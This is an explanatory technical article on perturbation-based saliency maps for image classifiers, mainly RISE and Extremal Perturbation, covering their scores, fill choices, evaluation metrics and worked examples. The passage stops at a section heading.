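# Extremal Perturbation and RISE: saliency maps from input perturbation, their computing cost and their hand-chosen settings

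## What a saliency map from input perturbation measures

RISE and Extremal Perturbation explain a single prediction of an image classifier, a program that scores a picture for each class it has learned, such as "goldfish" or "tennis ball". Both methods hide parts of the picture, run the classifier on what remains and record how the score changes. The result is a saliency map, an array the size of the picture in which each number is a pixel's importance to one output of the classifier.

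*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the method of the same name, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) introduced Extremal Perturbation. People use the saliency maps these methods produce mainly to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence. *RISE* shows a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network, also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the network's training pictures contained few black sheep. *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) gives a higher-stakes example, in which a model classes a biopsy as malignant, perhaps because of the shape of the cells or because of a smudge on the slide.

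### From picture to score

These methods treat a classifier as a function f that takes an image x, a grid of pixels with three colour values each, and returns the score for one class. A network that distinguishes 1,000 classes returns 1,000 scores, and the user picks the one to explain. Each class has its own map, so the maps for "sheep" and "cow" on the same photograph may look nothing alike. The methods try to find which pixels the chosen score depends on, out of 50,176 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size.

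Running f once on the original image cannot settle that, so the user compares it with altered images. These are made with a mask m, an array of values from 0 to 1 over the image. A value of 1 keeps a pixel, 0 hides it, and anything in between hides it partly. The perturbation is the change the mask makes to the hidden pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues multiply the image by the mask, which turns hidden pixels black, while Fong and colleagues blur them.

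Each evaluation of f on a perturbed image is a query. Suppose the score for "dog" is 0.9 on the whole image and 0.2 when a mask hides the dog's head. The drop of 0.7 shows that the score depends on something in the hidden area. It doesn't show which pixels in that area matter, or whether hiding another area would have lowered the score as much.

Many explanation methods make queries like this one and reduce the results to one number per pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 of them by how they remove part of the input, which behaviour of the model they record, and how they summarise each part's influence. The main difference between RISE, Extremal Perturbation and the older procedure from which both depart is how they summarise that influence.

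### Sliding a grey square

That older procedure is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier locates the object in a picture or just uses the surroundings. They covered part of the image with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, moved the square and recorded again. As *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the routine, the square travels by a fixed step from left to right and top to bottom until it has crossed the whole image, and the recorded changes form a heat map. The importance of a position is the fall in the score:

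importance = f(whole image) − f(image with the square at that position)

One of Zeiler and Fergus's test pictures shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. They also mapped the most probable label for each position of the square. For most positions it stayed "pomeranian", but with the face covered and the ball in view it became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to the text on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. Someone who looked only at that feature would have misidentified the part of the car that most affected the class probability.

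Occlusion is easy to understand and needs a modest number of queries. When Petsiuk and colleagues ran it for comparison, they used a 64-pixel square and a step of 8 pixels. If the square stays inside the frame of a 224-pixel image, it has 21 positions in each direction, which requires 441 queries.

The first problem with this method is choosing the size of the square. A small square leaves so much of a large object visible that the score may hardly move, while a large square changes the score but shows only that something in a big area mattered. Cooper and colleagues point out that users cannot know the scale of the important features in advance, so they may have to repeat the sweep with several sizes before the map is informative.

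The other limit is that the square, whatever its size, hides only one place at a time. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the problem with a tiny network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, hiding either one leaves the output at 1, so occlusion assigns zero importance to each, although hiding both would bring the output down to 0. Photographs often contain this kind of redundancy, such as two animals of the same species, or a face and a body that are each enough to identify the species.

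The obvious remedy is to hide several parts at once, but there are too many combinations to test them all. If an image is divided into 49 cells, there are 49 ways to hide a single cell, but 2^49, or about 563 trillion, ways to choose which cells to hide. RISE and Extremal Perturbation both get useful information without testing every combination.

### An average, or a smallest region

For each pixel, RISE measures the model's average score when that pixel is visible and other pixels are hidden at random. It estimates this by averaging thousands of random masks, each weighted by the model's score for the masked image.

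Extremal Perturbation looks for the smallest region that alone keeps the score above a chosen threshold. It uses gradient descent to adjust a smooth mask of fixed area until the score is as high as the search can make it. It repeats this for several areas and picks the smallest one that reaches the threshold.

For example, suppose an image has three parts, where A and B each show a goldfish and C shows only water. The score for "goldfish" is 1 when at least one fish is visible and 0 otherwise. Each part is visible half the time, independently of the others.

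| Part | Fall in score when hidden alone (occlusion) | Average score when visible (RISE) | Enough on its own? (Extremal Perturbation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fish) | 0 | 1 | yes |
| B (fish) | 0 | 1 | yes |
| C (water) | 0 | 0.75 | no |

Occlusion produces a blank map. RISE correctly ranks both fish above the water, but it still gives the water 0.75, because at least one fish is also visible in three quarters of the masks that show the water. A RISE value therefore means little except in comparison with the other values in the same map. Covert and colleagues note that RISE is close to the Banzhaf value, a measure from game theory of how much a player contributes to a coalition. Unlike RISE, the Banzhaf value subtracts the average score when the part is hidden, which here would give 0.5 for each fish and 0 for the water.

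The smallest sufficient region in the toy case is either fish alone. A user who gets back a mask around A learns that A is enough, but learns nothing about B. A search for the smallest region whose removal destroys the score would have to include both fish. However, a sufficient region carries a guarantee that an average does not. Fong and colleagues stress that if the mask really is the smallest, no smaller region can hold the score above the threshold, so a single mask characterises a whole family of perturbations. In practice, this guarantee depends on the search finding the best mask, and gradient descent can settle on one that is good but not the best.

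### What the user must be able to see

Occlusion and RISE only query the model, which Petsiuk and colleagues call treating it as a black box. The literature on auditing AI systems uses the same term. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access, including the weights, the activations (the values the network's units compute on the way to the output), the gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access covers the many forms of partial access in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same three levels.

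For saliency maps, it helps to distinguish white-box access to gradients from white-box access to particular layers. Extremal Perturbation, in its basic form, needs gradient access. The user must be able to compute, by backpropagation, how the score changes with each input value, because these gradients guide the search for the mask. The user does not need to read any particular layer, and authors disagree about whether the method still counts as model-agnostic, meaning independent of the model's architecture.

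*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a popular method that uses no masks but needs access to a network's convolutional layers. The method starts from the last convolutional layer of an image network, whose activations form a stack of small grids that each respond to some visual feature. For each grid, it computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the grid's values and averages it into a single weight. It then takes the weighted sum of the grids and sets negative values to zero. On the VGG network, this gives a coarse map of 14 by 14 values. The method takes very little compute, since it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but it works only on networks with convolutional layers.

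Perturbation maps differ from most other attribution maps in meaning as well as in access. Fong and colleagues complain that most attribution methods don't start from a definition of what makes a region important, and that researchers justify the maps afterwards by showing that they match the visible objects or that perturbing the highlighted regions changes the output. A perturbation map starts from a definition, so users know what its numbers represent before seeing them, whether or not they agree with the definition.

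Many users have only black-box access to a model. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024) observes that this is typically the only access to commercial models, such as GPT-4 through an API, which lets a customer's software send inputs and receive outputs. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) says the same of the most powerful generative models of its time. Cooper and colleagues also point to ensembles, which combine models of different kinds and so rarely suit a method built for one architecture.

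Being able to query a model may not be enough to run RISE, because RISE needs a score and some services return an answer without a probability. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* lists sampling probabilities under grey-box access. If a classifier returns only its top label, a user can still record 1 when the label appears and 0 when it does not, but this misses every change too small to alter the label.

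### Scoring a map

No one has a correct saliency map to compare a new one against, so researchers evaluate maps indirectly. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion and insertion scores, which test a map on the model itself.

The deletion score measures how quickly the model's score falls as pixels are removed in the order the map ranks them. The test starts with the whole image and sets pixels to zero in batches, most important first, querying the model after each batch until the image is black. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's score against the fraction of pixels removed. For example, if the model's score starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 as each quarter of the image is removed, the area is about 0.21. A poor map that ranks background pixels first might give 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, with an area of about 0.69. A lower area is better because removing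 the pixels that matter should make the model's score drop early.

The insertion score measures the reverse process, which starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most important first. If the model's score is 0.1 at the start, 0.7 after the first quarter of the pixels is restored, and 0.9 after each later quarter, the area under the curve is 0.75. A higher area is better here.

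Both scores depend on what replaces the missing pixels. For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues restored pixels onto a blurred canvas. On a plain canvas, the shape of the restored patch can itself mislead the classifier, which may mistake an oval patch for a balloon. A blurred canvas makes this less likely because it has fewer sharp edges. They rejected blurring for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so the score would barely fall.

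The pointing game instead compares the map with human annotation. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced it. Each map is made for an object known to be in the image, and it scores a hit if its highest point lies on an annotated example of that object and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses, calculated for each object category and then averaged, so 8 hits in 10 maps of dogs make 80% for "dog". The original version allowed a margin of 15 pixels around the object to avoid penalising methods with coarse maps. The paper also reported a separate result for difficult images, in which the target covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other kind of object is present, because almost any map will hit an object that fills the frame.

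The pointing game is flawed because it scores a map by how well it agrees with people. Cooper and colleagues imagine a model that recognises a fridge partly by the microwave near it. A faithful map might peak on the microwave, and the pointing game would count that as a miss. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same complaint using the example of a car on a road. If the road is part of the reason for the label "car", a map that shows it loses credit. A miss can mean either that the map is wrong about the model or that it correctly shows the model relying on something other than the object.

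## Choosing the output score and what replaces hidden pixels

Before generating any masks, a user of RISE or Extremal Perturbation must choose which model output to use as the score and what replaces the hidden pixels. The papers that introduced the two methods made different choices.

### Probability or raw class score

The last layer of an image network produces one raw score per class, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores, written z, into probabilities that add up to 1:

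probability of class c = exp(z_c) / sum of exp(z) over all classes

Petsiuk and colleagues weight their masks by this probability. Fong and colleagues use the raw class score, before softmax.

The difference appears when a picture contains more than one candidate class. Suppose a three-class network scores a photograph of a dog and a cat on grass, and masks hide one animal, both or neither. The numbers in this example are invented.

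| Animals visible | Raw score, dog | Raw score, cat | Raw score, ball | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Dog only | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Cat only | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

Hiding the cat slightly lowers the raw score for "dog", perhaps because the cat's fur also counted a little towards "dog". But the probability of "dog" nearly doubles, because the raw score for "cat" falls sharply and "dog" now takes a larger share of the total.

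This affects the RISE map. If each animal is visible half the time, independently of the other, the average probability of "dog" is 0.72 when the dog is visible, 0.26 when the cat is visible and 0.45 when the grass is visible. A RISE map made with probabilities therefore ranks the cat well below the grass, as evidence against "dog". With raw scores, the averages are 4.75, 3.0 and 2.88 in the same order, so the cat ranks slightly above the grass. Both maps are correct, but the probability map shows what makes the network choose "dog" over its other classes, while the raw-score map shows what raises the score for "dog" alone.

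Probabilities also level off near 1. If the raw scores are 12 for "dog" and 2 for each of two other classes, a mask that cuts the dog score to 8 lowers its probability only from 0.9999 to 0.995. A map made with probabilities would barely show the loss of a third of the raw score.

Raw scores have a different weakness: they have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it affects an Extremal Perturbation threshold such as "half the original score". If the original score is 5, the threshold is 2.5. After the shift, the score is 15 and the threshold is 7.5, which corresponds to −2.5 on the old scale and is much easier to reach. Fong and colleagues allow the threshold to be any fraction of the original score, but in their experiments they set it to the full original score, where the added constant cancels out.

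A partial image can meet this requirement because hiding pixels can raise a raw score as well as lower it. In the paper's porcupine example, the best region covering about 15% of the image scores higher than the whole photograph.

A possible compromise is to use the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which Covert and colleagues list among the outputs that such methods can explain. The log-odds still depend on the scores of rival classes but have no upper limit. In the example with the raw score of 12, they fall by 4, the same amount as the raw score.

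Extremal Perturbation explains the score of the correct class, while RISE, in its tests on the ImageNet photo collection, explains the class that the network ranks first. These classes differ only when the network makes a mistake. In that case, a map for the correct class shows the evidence for the right answer, while a map for the top-ranked class shows what led to the wrong one, which is usually what someone debugging the network wants.

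### Words in a caption and boxes around objects

RISE needs only one number per masked image, so it can explain models that are not classifiers, provided the user can define that number. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a captioning model, which writes a sentence about a picture one word at a time. The score is the probability of the next word, given the image and the words before it:

score of word k = P(word k | image, words 1 to k − 1)

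For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", the map for "carriage" comes from fixing the words "A horse and", running the model on each masked image and recording the probability of "carriage" as the next word. The user can supply any sentence, including one the model didn't write, and the paper shows a map for the arbitrary word "white". The earlier words also affect the score. "Carriage" is fairly likely after "A horse and" even if the picture is blank, and no mask can remove that part of the probability.

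Object detectors are harder because they return a list of boxes, and the list can change in length and order from one masked image to the next. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2021) introduced D-RISE to deal with this. The user picks one detected box as the target. For each masked image, D-RISE compares every new box with the target and multiplies three numbers:

- the overlap of the two boxes, as their shared area divided by the total area they cover
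- the cosine similarity of their class probabilities, which is 1 when the two lists are proportional
- the detector's confidence that the new box contains any object at all, if the detector reports one

The mask's weight is the highest product among the new boxes. For example, a box with an overlap of 0.8, a similarity of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.95 scores 0.68. A box of exactly the right class but with an overlap of 0.05 scores at most 0.05. Because the numbers are multiplied, a box must match the target in both place and class to score high. D-RISE then averages the masks as RISE does.

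### What to put in the hidden pixels

Most models cannot accept a picture with holes in it, so something has to fill them. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, write the perturbed image as

perturbed image = m × x + (1 − m) × a

where x is the original image, m the mask and a the replacement, which they call the baseline image. At a mask value of 0.5, the original and the replacement mix equally.

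The simplest replacement for a hidden pixel is zero, though the colour this produces depends on when the mask is applied. RISE dims pixels towards zero, which is black in raw pixel values, but most image networks first subtract the average colour of their training pictures. If the average red value is 120, a red value of 120 becomes 0 and a red value of 0 becomes −120. Brunke and colleagues point out that RISE applies its masks after this step, so its hidden pixels take on the average colour, which is a dull grey. Masking the raw image instead gives black patches, and possibly a different saliency map.

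Extremal Perturbation blurs the hidden pixels instead. A mask value of 0.5 means half the maximum blur, which the program looks up in a stack of progressively blurrier copies of the image. Fong and colleagues also offer a version that fades pixels towards black as the mask value falls.

Blur avoids hard edges and keeps the colours plausible, but it leaves some of the content behind. Covert and colleagues note that it does not remove large shapes with little fine detail, such as mountains, and argue that it therefore does not fully remove anything. Brunke and colleagues found that a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 or 5 pixels, both used in earlier research, can leave the probability of the class far above zero even when it covers the entire image. They used 10, which brings the probability close to zero. A user can check a blur's width by running the model once on a completely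 hidden image.

Cooper and colleagues fill each hidden region with its average colour, the local mean, which blends in better than a uniform grey would. A patch of sky, for example, becomes flat blue.

A more ambitious option is to generate new content. FIDO-CA, one of the methods that Covert and colleagues catalogue, uses a generative model to paint the hidden area to match what is still visible. Ideally, the user would average the model's output over everything that could plausibly fill the gap:

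score with only the visible part S = average of f(X) over images X that agree with x on S

Covert and colleagues argue that only this definition is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. They also say that it is hard to compute, and a generative model only approximates it. The definition can also produce surprising maps. If a mask hides a dog's head but leaves the body, a good generator may fill in another dog's head. The score then stays high, and the map gives the head little importance. This is correct under the definition, since the body already implies a head, but it doesn't show a user whether the network uses the head.

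Finally, the replacement can itself be the result of optimisation. In *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023), Joseph Enguehard introduced ExtremalMask, which applies the idea of a learned mask to data such as hospital measurements over time. A grey patch has no obvious equivalent there, and a heart rate of zero means something very different from a missing reading. ExtremalMask trains a small neural network to produce the replacement values while it searches for the mask. In its preservation form it minimises a sum of three terms:

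λ1 × size of the mask + λ2 × size of the replacement values + change in the model's output

The middle term is needed because the small network takes the original data as input. Without a penalty, it could copy the important values into the hidden positions, which would preserve the output even with an empty mask. This approach requires training a second network and choosing two weights, λ1 and λ2.

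### How much the replacement changes the map

Cooper and colleagues compared replacing hidden pixels with the local mean, zero and a Gaussian blur in their own method, Hierarchical Perturbation. The local mean did better by around 1% on the pointing game. They call the improvement marginal, but differences between methods on this test are often no larger. On COCO photos, for example, they report 54.6% for Hierarchical Perturbation and 55.6% for RISE. If the methods being compared use different replacements, readers could easily mistake a gain from the replacement for a gain from the method.

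The pointing game scores only the highest point of a map, so it can miss large changes elsewhere. Brunke and colleagues compared whole maps. They ran RISE on ResNet-50, filling hidden pixels with black, mid-grey, white, the average colour or a strong blur. RISE's masks are random, so two maps differ even with the same fill. To limit this, they used 16,384 masks per map and kept only images for which independent runs agreed closely. In a picture of a group, the choice of fill changed how many people the map highlighted. In a picture of a bird, the map highlighted the left wing with one fill and the feet with another. These are a few chosen examples, so they show that the effect can be large but not how often it is.

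Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, used ReX, a program that searches for a minimal set of pixels sufficient to keep the classifier's label when everything else is masked. The table gives the average share of an ImageNet photograph that this set covers when it must also keep more than 90% of the original confidence.

| Fill value | ResNet-50 | RegNetY-12GF | EfficientNet-V2 |
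|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.0% | 6.3% | 17.4% |
| Average | 13.0% | 6.7% | 17.4% |
| Minimum | 20.3% | 10.2% | 18.3% |
| Maximum | 21.8% | 9.7% | 18.5% |

On ResNet-50, changing the fill from zero to the maximum value doubles the size of the region, while on EfficientNet-V2 the fill hardly affects it. ReX is a different method from Extremal Perturbation, but both report how little of an image is enough, and these figures suggest that the amount depends on the fill as well as on the image. A user who reports that 11% of a picture is enough should also report the fill.

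### The objection from unnatural inputs

These measurements reflect the main objection to perturbation methods. An image classifier learns from whole photographs. A photograph with grey blobs or blurred patches is unlike anything in its training data, so its output on that image may reveal little about how it handled the original. When the score falls, the user cannot tell how much of the fall comes from the missing content and how much from the patch.

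Chanchal and colleagues give the example of an ibex photograph that EfficientNet-V2 classifies correctly. For each of four fill values, the search found a small set of pixels that kept the label "ibex" but included no part of the animal. An image of a platypus gave the same result. In such cases, the label seems to come from the remaining pixels together with the colour and shape of the masked area.

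The objection affects the two methods differently. If masking lowered every score by the same amount, the exact RISE average would drop equally at every pixel and the pixels' ranking would stay the same. RISE goes wrong when the artefact depends on where the mask falls. Extremal Perturbation is more exposed because it searches for masks with an extreme effect, so it will find artefacts that raise the score. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that an unrestricted search usually ends in pathological masks that trigger adversarial effects, which are large changes in output caused by input changes that would hardly matter to a person.

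Both methods keep their masks smooth. RISE enlarges coarse random grids to produce soft edges, and Extremal Perturbation allows only masks above a minimum smoothness. Smoothing is sensible, but the evidence that soft edges help is mixed. When Cooper and colleagues tried soft-edged masks in their own method, it performed slightly worse. They suspect that people prefer smooth masks because sharp edges look wrong to them, which isn't evidence about the network.

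Another response to this objection is to train a model on inputs with missing parts. Covert and colleagues describe methods that hide parts of the input during training, so that the model learns to treat zero as "missing", and others that train a second model to imitate the first when parts are absent. This addresses the objection directly, but the user has to train a model, and the explanation may describe the new model better than the one in use.

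One could also defend unnatural inputs as a way to test what a network will accept. The score on a masked image is a real output of the model, and if EfficientNet-V2 labels a patchwork with no ibex in it "ibex", that is worth knowing. This defence doesn't help most users of saliency maps, who want to know why the network labelled the original photograph as it did.

### Switching off part of the network

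Chanchal and colleagues propose masking the network instead of the image. Their method, Activation-Deactivation, passes the original image through the network together with the mask and sets to zero the internal values that come from hidden pixels. ConvAD is their version for convolutional networks.

1. A convolutional layer computes each of its outputs from a small window of the layer before. ConvAD calculates what fraction of that window is visible.
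2. If the fraction is above a threshold τ, the output counts as visible. Otherwise it counts as hidden.
3. Before the next convolution, and around any step that changes the size of the grid, ConvAD sets the hidden outputs to zero and carries the updated mask forward.

For example, if 3 of the 9 positions in a window are visible, the fraction is 0.33, so the output is kept with τ = 0, which the researchers used throughout, but not with τ = 0.5. The paper proves that the altered network gives exactly the same output as the original when the mask hides nothing.

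They tested ConvAD on the three networks in the table above, with 150 images from each of three photo collections. To measure robustness, they pasted each minimal set of pixels onto 100 plain backgrounds, and separately onto 100 photographs of other classes, and counted how often the network still gave the original label. They report that ConvAD beat the other approaches by 30–40% in average robustness, and that other networks gave its sets the same label up to 22% more often. No single fill value was best across networks and collections. On photographic backgrounds, even ConvAD's sets kept their label only about 20% of the time at the strictest confidence level.

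Part of ConvAD's gain may come from the size of its sets. On the same ImageNet test as in the table, they covered 23.8% of the image for ResNet-50, 15.9% for RegNetY and 26.7% for EfficientNet-V2, more than the sets from any fill value. A network should recognise a larger piece of the animal more easily when the background changes. ConvAD's advantage on plain backgrounds was also clearest for RegNetY and EfficientNet-V2, where its sets exceeded the others in size by the widest margin. Chanchal and colleagues use the same argument to dismiss the high transfer rate of a rival technique whose sets were far larger still. In ConvAD's favour, its sets overlap only modestly with those from the fill values, so they are not just the same regions with a wider border. A comparison at equal size would show whether size explains part of the gain.

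The method also doesn't fully avoid the problem. Windows that straddle the edge of the mask mix hidden and visible pixels, so some hidden content leaks through, and masks made of many scattered fragments leak most. Zeros inside a network are also a kind of replacement, although many convolutional networks routinely process zeros because they pad the borders of pictures with them.

The larger difficulty for RISE is that ConvAD requires the user to modify the network's internals. ConvAD also works only on convolutional networks. Chanchal and colleagues tested it with ReX, Grad-CAM and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the scores of masked images), but not with RISE or Extremal Perturbation. Someone who can only send images to a model still has to choose a fill. The safeguard that takes the least computation is to make the map twice with different fills and trust only the regions that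 appear in both, which doubles the number of queries.

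## Computing a RISE map

Once the user has chosen the score and the replacement, RISE needs only random masks and one model query per mask. Petsiuk and colleagues derive the procedure from a definition of importance.

### From the definition to a weighted average

The importance of a pixel is the model's expected score given that the pixel is visible:

S(λ) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

Here λ is a pixel, M is a random mask, x ⊙ M is the image multiplied by the mask pixel by pixel, and E is the average over masks. For now, the mask contains only 0s and 1s. Written out as a sum over every possible mask m, the definition becomes

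S(λ) = Σ f(x ⊙ m) · P[M = m | M(λ) = 1]

The conditional probability is the probability of drawing m and having λ visible, divided by the probability that λ is visible. If m shows the pixel, the first of these is just P[M = m], and if m hides the pixel, it is 0. Since m(λ) is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, m(λ) · P[M = m] covers both:

S(λ) = (1 / P[M(λ) = 1]) · Σ f(x ⊙ m) · m(λ) · P[M = m]

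The mask is 1 where a pixel is visible and 0 where it is hidden, so its mean value at pixel λ, E[M(λ)], is the probability that λ is visible.

This sum has far too many terms to compute, so RISE estimates it from N masks drawn at random. Likely masks turn up more often in the sample, so a plain average takes care of P[M = m]:

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M(λ)])) · Σ f(x ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ), summed over the N masks

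The user multiplies each mask by its score, adds up the results and divides the sum by the number of masks times the mean mask. If every pixel is visible with probability p, the mean mask is p everywhere. With 8,000 masks and p = 0.5, the divisor is 4,000, the number of masks expected to show any given pixel.

Dividing every pixel by the same constant doesn't change the pixels' ranking, and some programs leave out part of the constant. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise*, a widely available implementation, divides by N but not by p, so at p = 0.5 its values are half as large as the formula's. It also passes each raw class score through a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), whereas Petsiuk and colleagues use the softmax probability. The sigmoid suits networks that predict each class separately. A user whose network already ends in a softmax should remove the sigmoid, which would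 otherwise squeeze probabilities between 0 and 1 into the range from 0.5 to 0.73.

### Drawing the masks

Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons not to mask each pixel independently at random, which would be the simplest method. First, masking scattered pixels can cause the adversarial effects that are also a problem for Extremal Perturbation. Second, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 2^50,176 possible masks of this kind, and a larger space of masks takes more samples to cover.

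Masks made this way also hide about the same fraction of every large region. In a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, flipping a fair coin for each pixel leaves 512 of the 1,024 visible on average, with a standard deviation of only 16. Almost no mask would hide a dog's head and leave its body visible, so the scores would contain little information about which of the two matters.

RISE therefore draws a coarse grid and enlarges it. For an image of H by W pixels:

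1. Draw a grid of h by w cells, setting each cell to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise.
2. Enlarge the grid to (h + 1)C_H by (w + 1)C_W pixels, where C_H is H/h and C_W is W/w, both rounded down. The enlargement uses bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cell centres with gradual transitions.
3. Crop a window of H by W pixels from the enlarged mask, starting at a random offset between (0, 0) and (C_H, C_W).

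For a 7 by 7 grid on a 224 by 224 pixel image, C_H and C_W are both 32. The enlarged mask is 256 by 256 pixels, one cell larger than the image in height and width, and the window can start up to 32 pixels from the top and from the left. Without the random offset, the cell boundaries would fall in the same places in every mask, and the grid would be visible in the finished map.

Rounding down makes the enlarged mask too small for some windows when the grid doesn't divide the image evenly. On a 300-pixel image with 7 cells, C_H is 42 and the enlarged mask is 336 pixels high, but a window that starts at 42 needs 342. Facebook's code avoids this by rounding up. According to its documentation, p is the probability of setting a cell to 0, but the code sets a cell to 1 with that probability. This makes no difference at the default of 0.5, but someone who follows the documentation and enters 0.3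 to hide 30% of the cells will hide 70%.

Interpolation also makes the procedure match the definition less closely, since the masks now contain values between 0 and 1. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) points out that this step must be ignored for a RISE value to be exactly the mean score with the pixel visible. With interpolation, the value is a weighted mean, in which a mask that shows the pixel at 30% brightness gets 0.3 times the weight of a mask that shows it fully.

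### A worked example

We can compute the map exactly for an image with only four cells, A, B, C and D. In this example, each cell is visible with probability 0.5, there is no interpolation, and the model's output depends only on A and B.

| Visible | Share of masks | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/4 | 0.9 |
| A but not B | 1/4 | 0.3 |
| B but not A | 1/4 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0.1 |

When A is visible, the output is 0.9 if B is also visible and 0.3 if it is not. Each case occurs half the time, so the importance of A is (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.60. When B is visible, the output is 0.9 or 0.1 depending on A, so the importance of B is (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.50. Whether C or D is visible is independent of A and B, so C and D each have an importance of 0.35, the average of all four outputs.

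The formula gives the same answer when applied to all 16 possible masks. Eight of them show A. Four of those also show B and score 0.9, and the other four score 0.3, for a total of 4.8. Dividing by N times the mean mask, 16 × 0.5 = 8, gives 0.60.

C and D score 0.35 even though they don't affect the output, like the water in the goldfish example. An irrelevant pixel receives the model's average score over all masks, and this background level varies from image to image. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) shows one map with values from 0.016 to 0.023 and another with values from 0.375 to 0.550, so no single threshold could separate the important pixels from the rest in both.

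### What the colours mean

People usually view a RISE map as a heat map, with red for the highest values and blue for the lowest. If the program stretches the colours over each map's range, those two maps look equally vivid, even though the first map's values span 0.007 and the second's span 0.175. In the four-cell example, A would be red, C and D blue, and B somewhat past the middle.

These colours show only the order of the pixels within one map and the relative size of the gaps between them, so a red pixel in one image may matter less than a blue pixel in another. Blue can mark either pixels that have no effect or pixels that count against the class. If some pixels count strongly against the class, the irrelevant background gets a mid-range colour and can be mistaken for weak support.

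Hatakeyama and colleagues remove this ambiguity with the same subtraction as the Banzhaf value:

debiased S(λ) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ] − E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 0 ]

The table applies this to the four cells.

| Cell | Average when visible | Average when hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

Irrelevant cells now score zero, and a cell that lowered the score would come out negative. The change needs no extra queries. In the sum over masks, the user replaces M_i(λ) / p with (M_i(λ) − p) / (p(1 − p)), which works out to

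debiased S = (original S − mean score over all masks) / (1 − p)

For A, this is (0.60 − 0.35) / 0.5 = 0.50. The mean score and p are the same for every pixel, so debiasing shifts and stretches the map without reordering its pixels. The deletion score, the insertion score and the pointing game depend only on that order, so debiasing doesn't change them. It does help the reader by giving the map a meaningful zero.

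Hatakeyama and colleagues judged the result by eye on ImageNet photographs. The backgrounds were near zero in all their examples. In a picture classed as "suit", the map was positive near the suit and negative near the necktie. That fits the earlier dog and cat example, since ImageNet has separate classes for ties.

The proof that irrelevant pixels score zero assumes that the masks hide each pixel independently, which RISE avoids doing. Neighbouring pixels in a real mask mostly appear and disappear together, so a patch of grass beside a dog's ear takes on some of the ear's importance. A pixel can also affect the output and still score zero, because opposite effects can cancel, although Hatakeyama and colleagues read a value close to zero as a sign that the pixel has almost no effect. For example, if a model's score is 0.8 when exactly one of two cells is visible and 0.2 otherwise, both cells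 have a debiased importance of zero, even though the output depends only on those two cells.

Ready-made software may debias the map by default. The open-source library xaitk-saliency provides the method both as separate components and as a complete version. Its scoring component, documented in xaitk-saliency's *RISEScoring*, takes a debiasing value called p1 that defaults to 0, which leaves the original map. The complete version, described in xaitk-saliency's *RISEStack*, debiases by default and passes the keep probability to the scoring step. Someone who assembles the components by hand needs to set p1 to match the masks, because subtracting the wrong p leaves part of the background in place. For object detectors, vision-explanation-methods' *Source code for vision_explanation_methods.explanations.drise* subtracts the average score by default. In the four-cell example, that would give 0.25,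 0.15, 0 and 0, the same pattern with values half as large.

Hatakeyama and colleagues also built MC-RISE, a version that separates the effect of colour. It paints each hidden cell red, green, blue, white or black at random and produces one map per colour. A positive value means painting the pixel that colour raises the score. Their traffic-sign network misclassified a "priority road" sign as "no vehicles", and the red map for the correct class was strongly positive at the centre of the sign. They suspect the photograph was overexposed and had lost its colour there. Dividing the masks among colours leaves fewer samples for each map. With 8,000 masks, half the cells hidden and five colours, about 800 masks paint any given cell red.

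### One set of queries for every class

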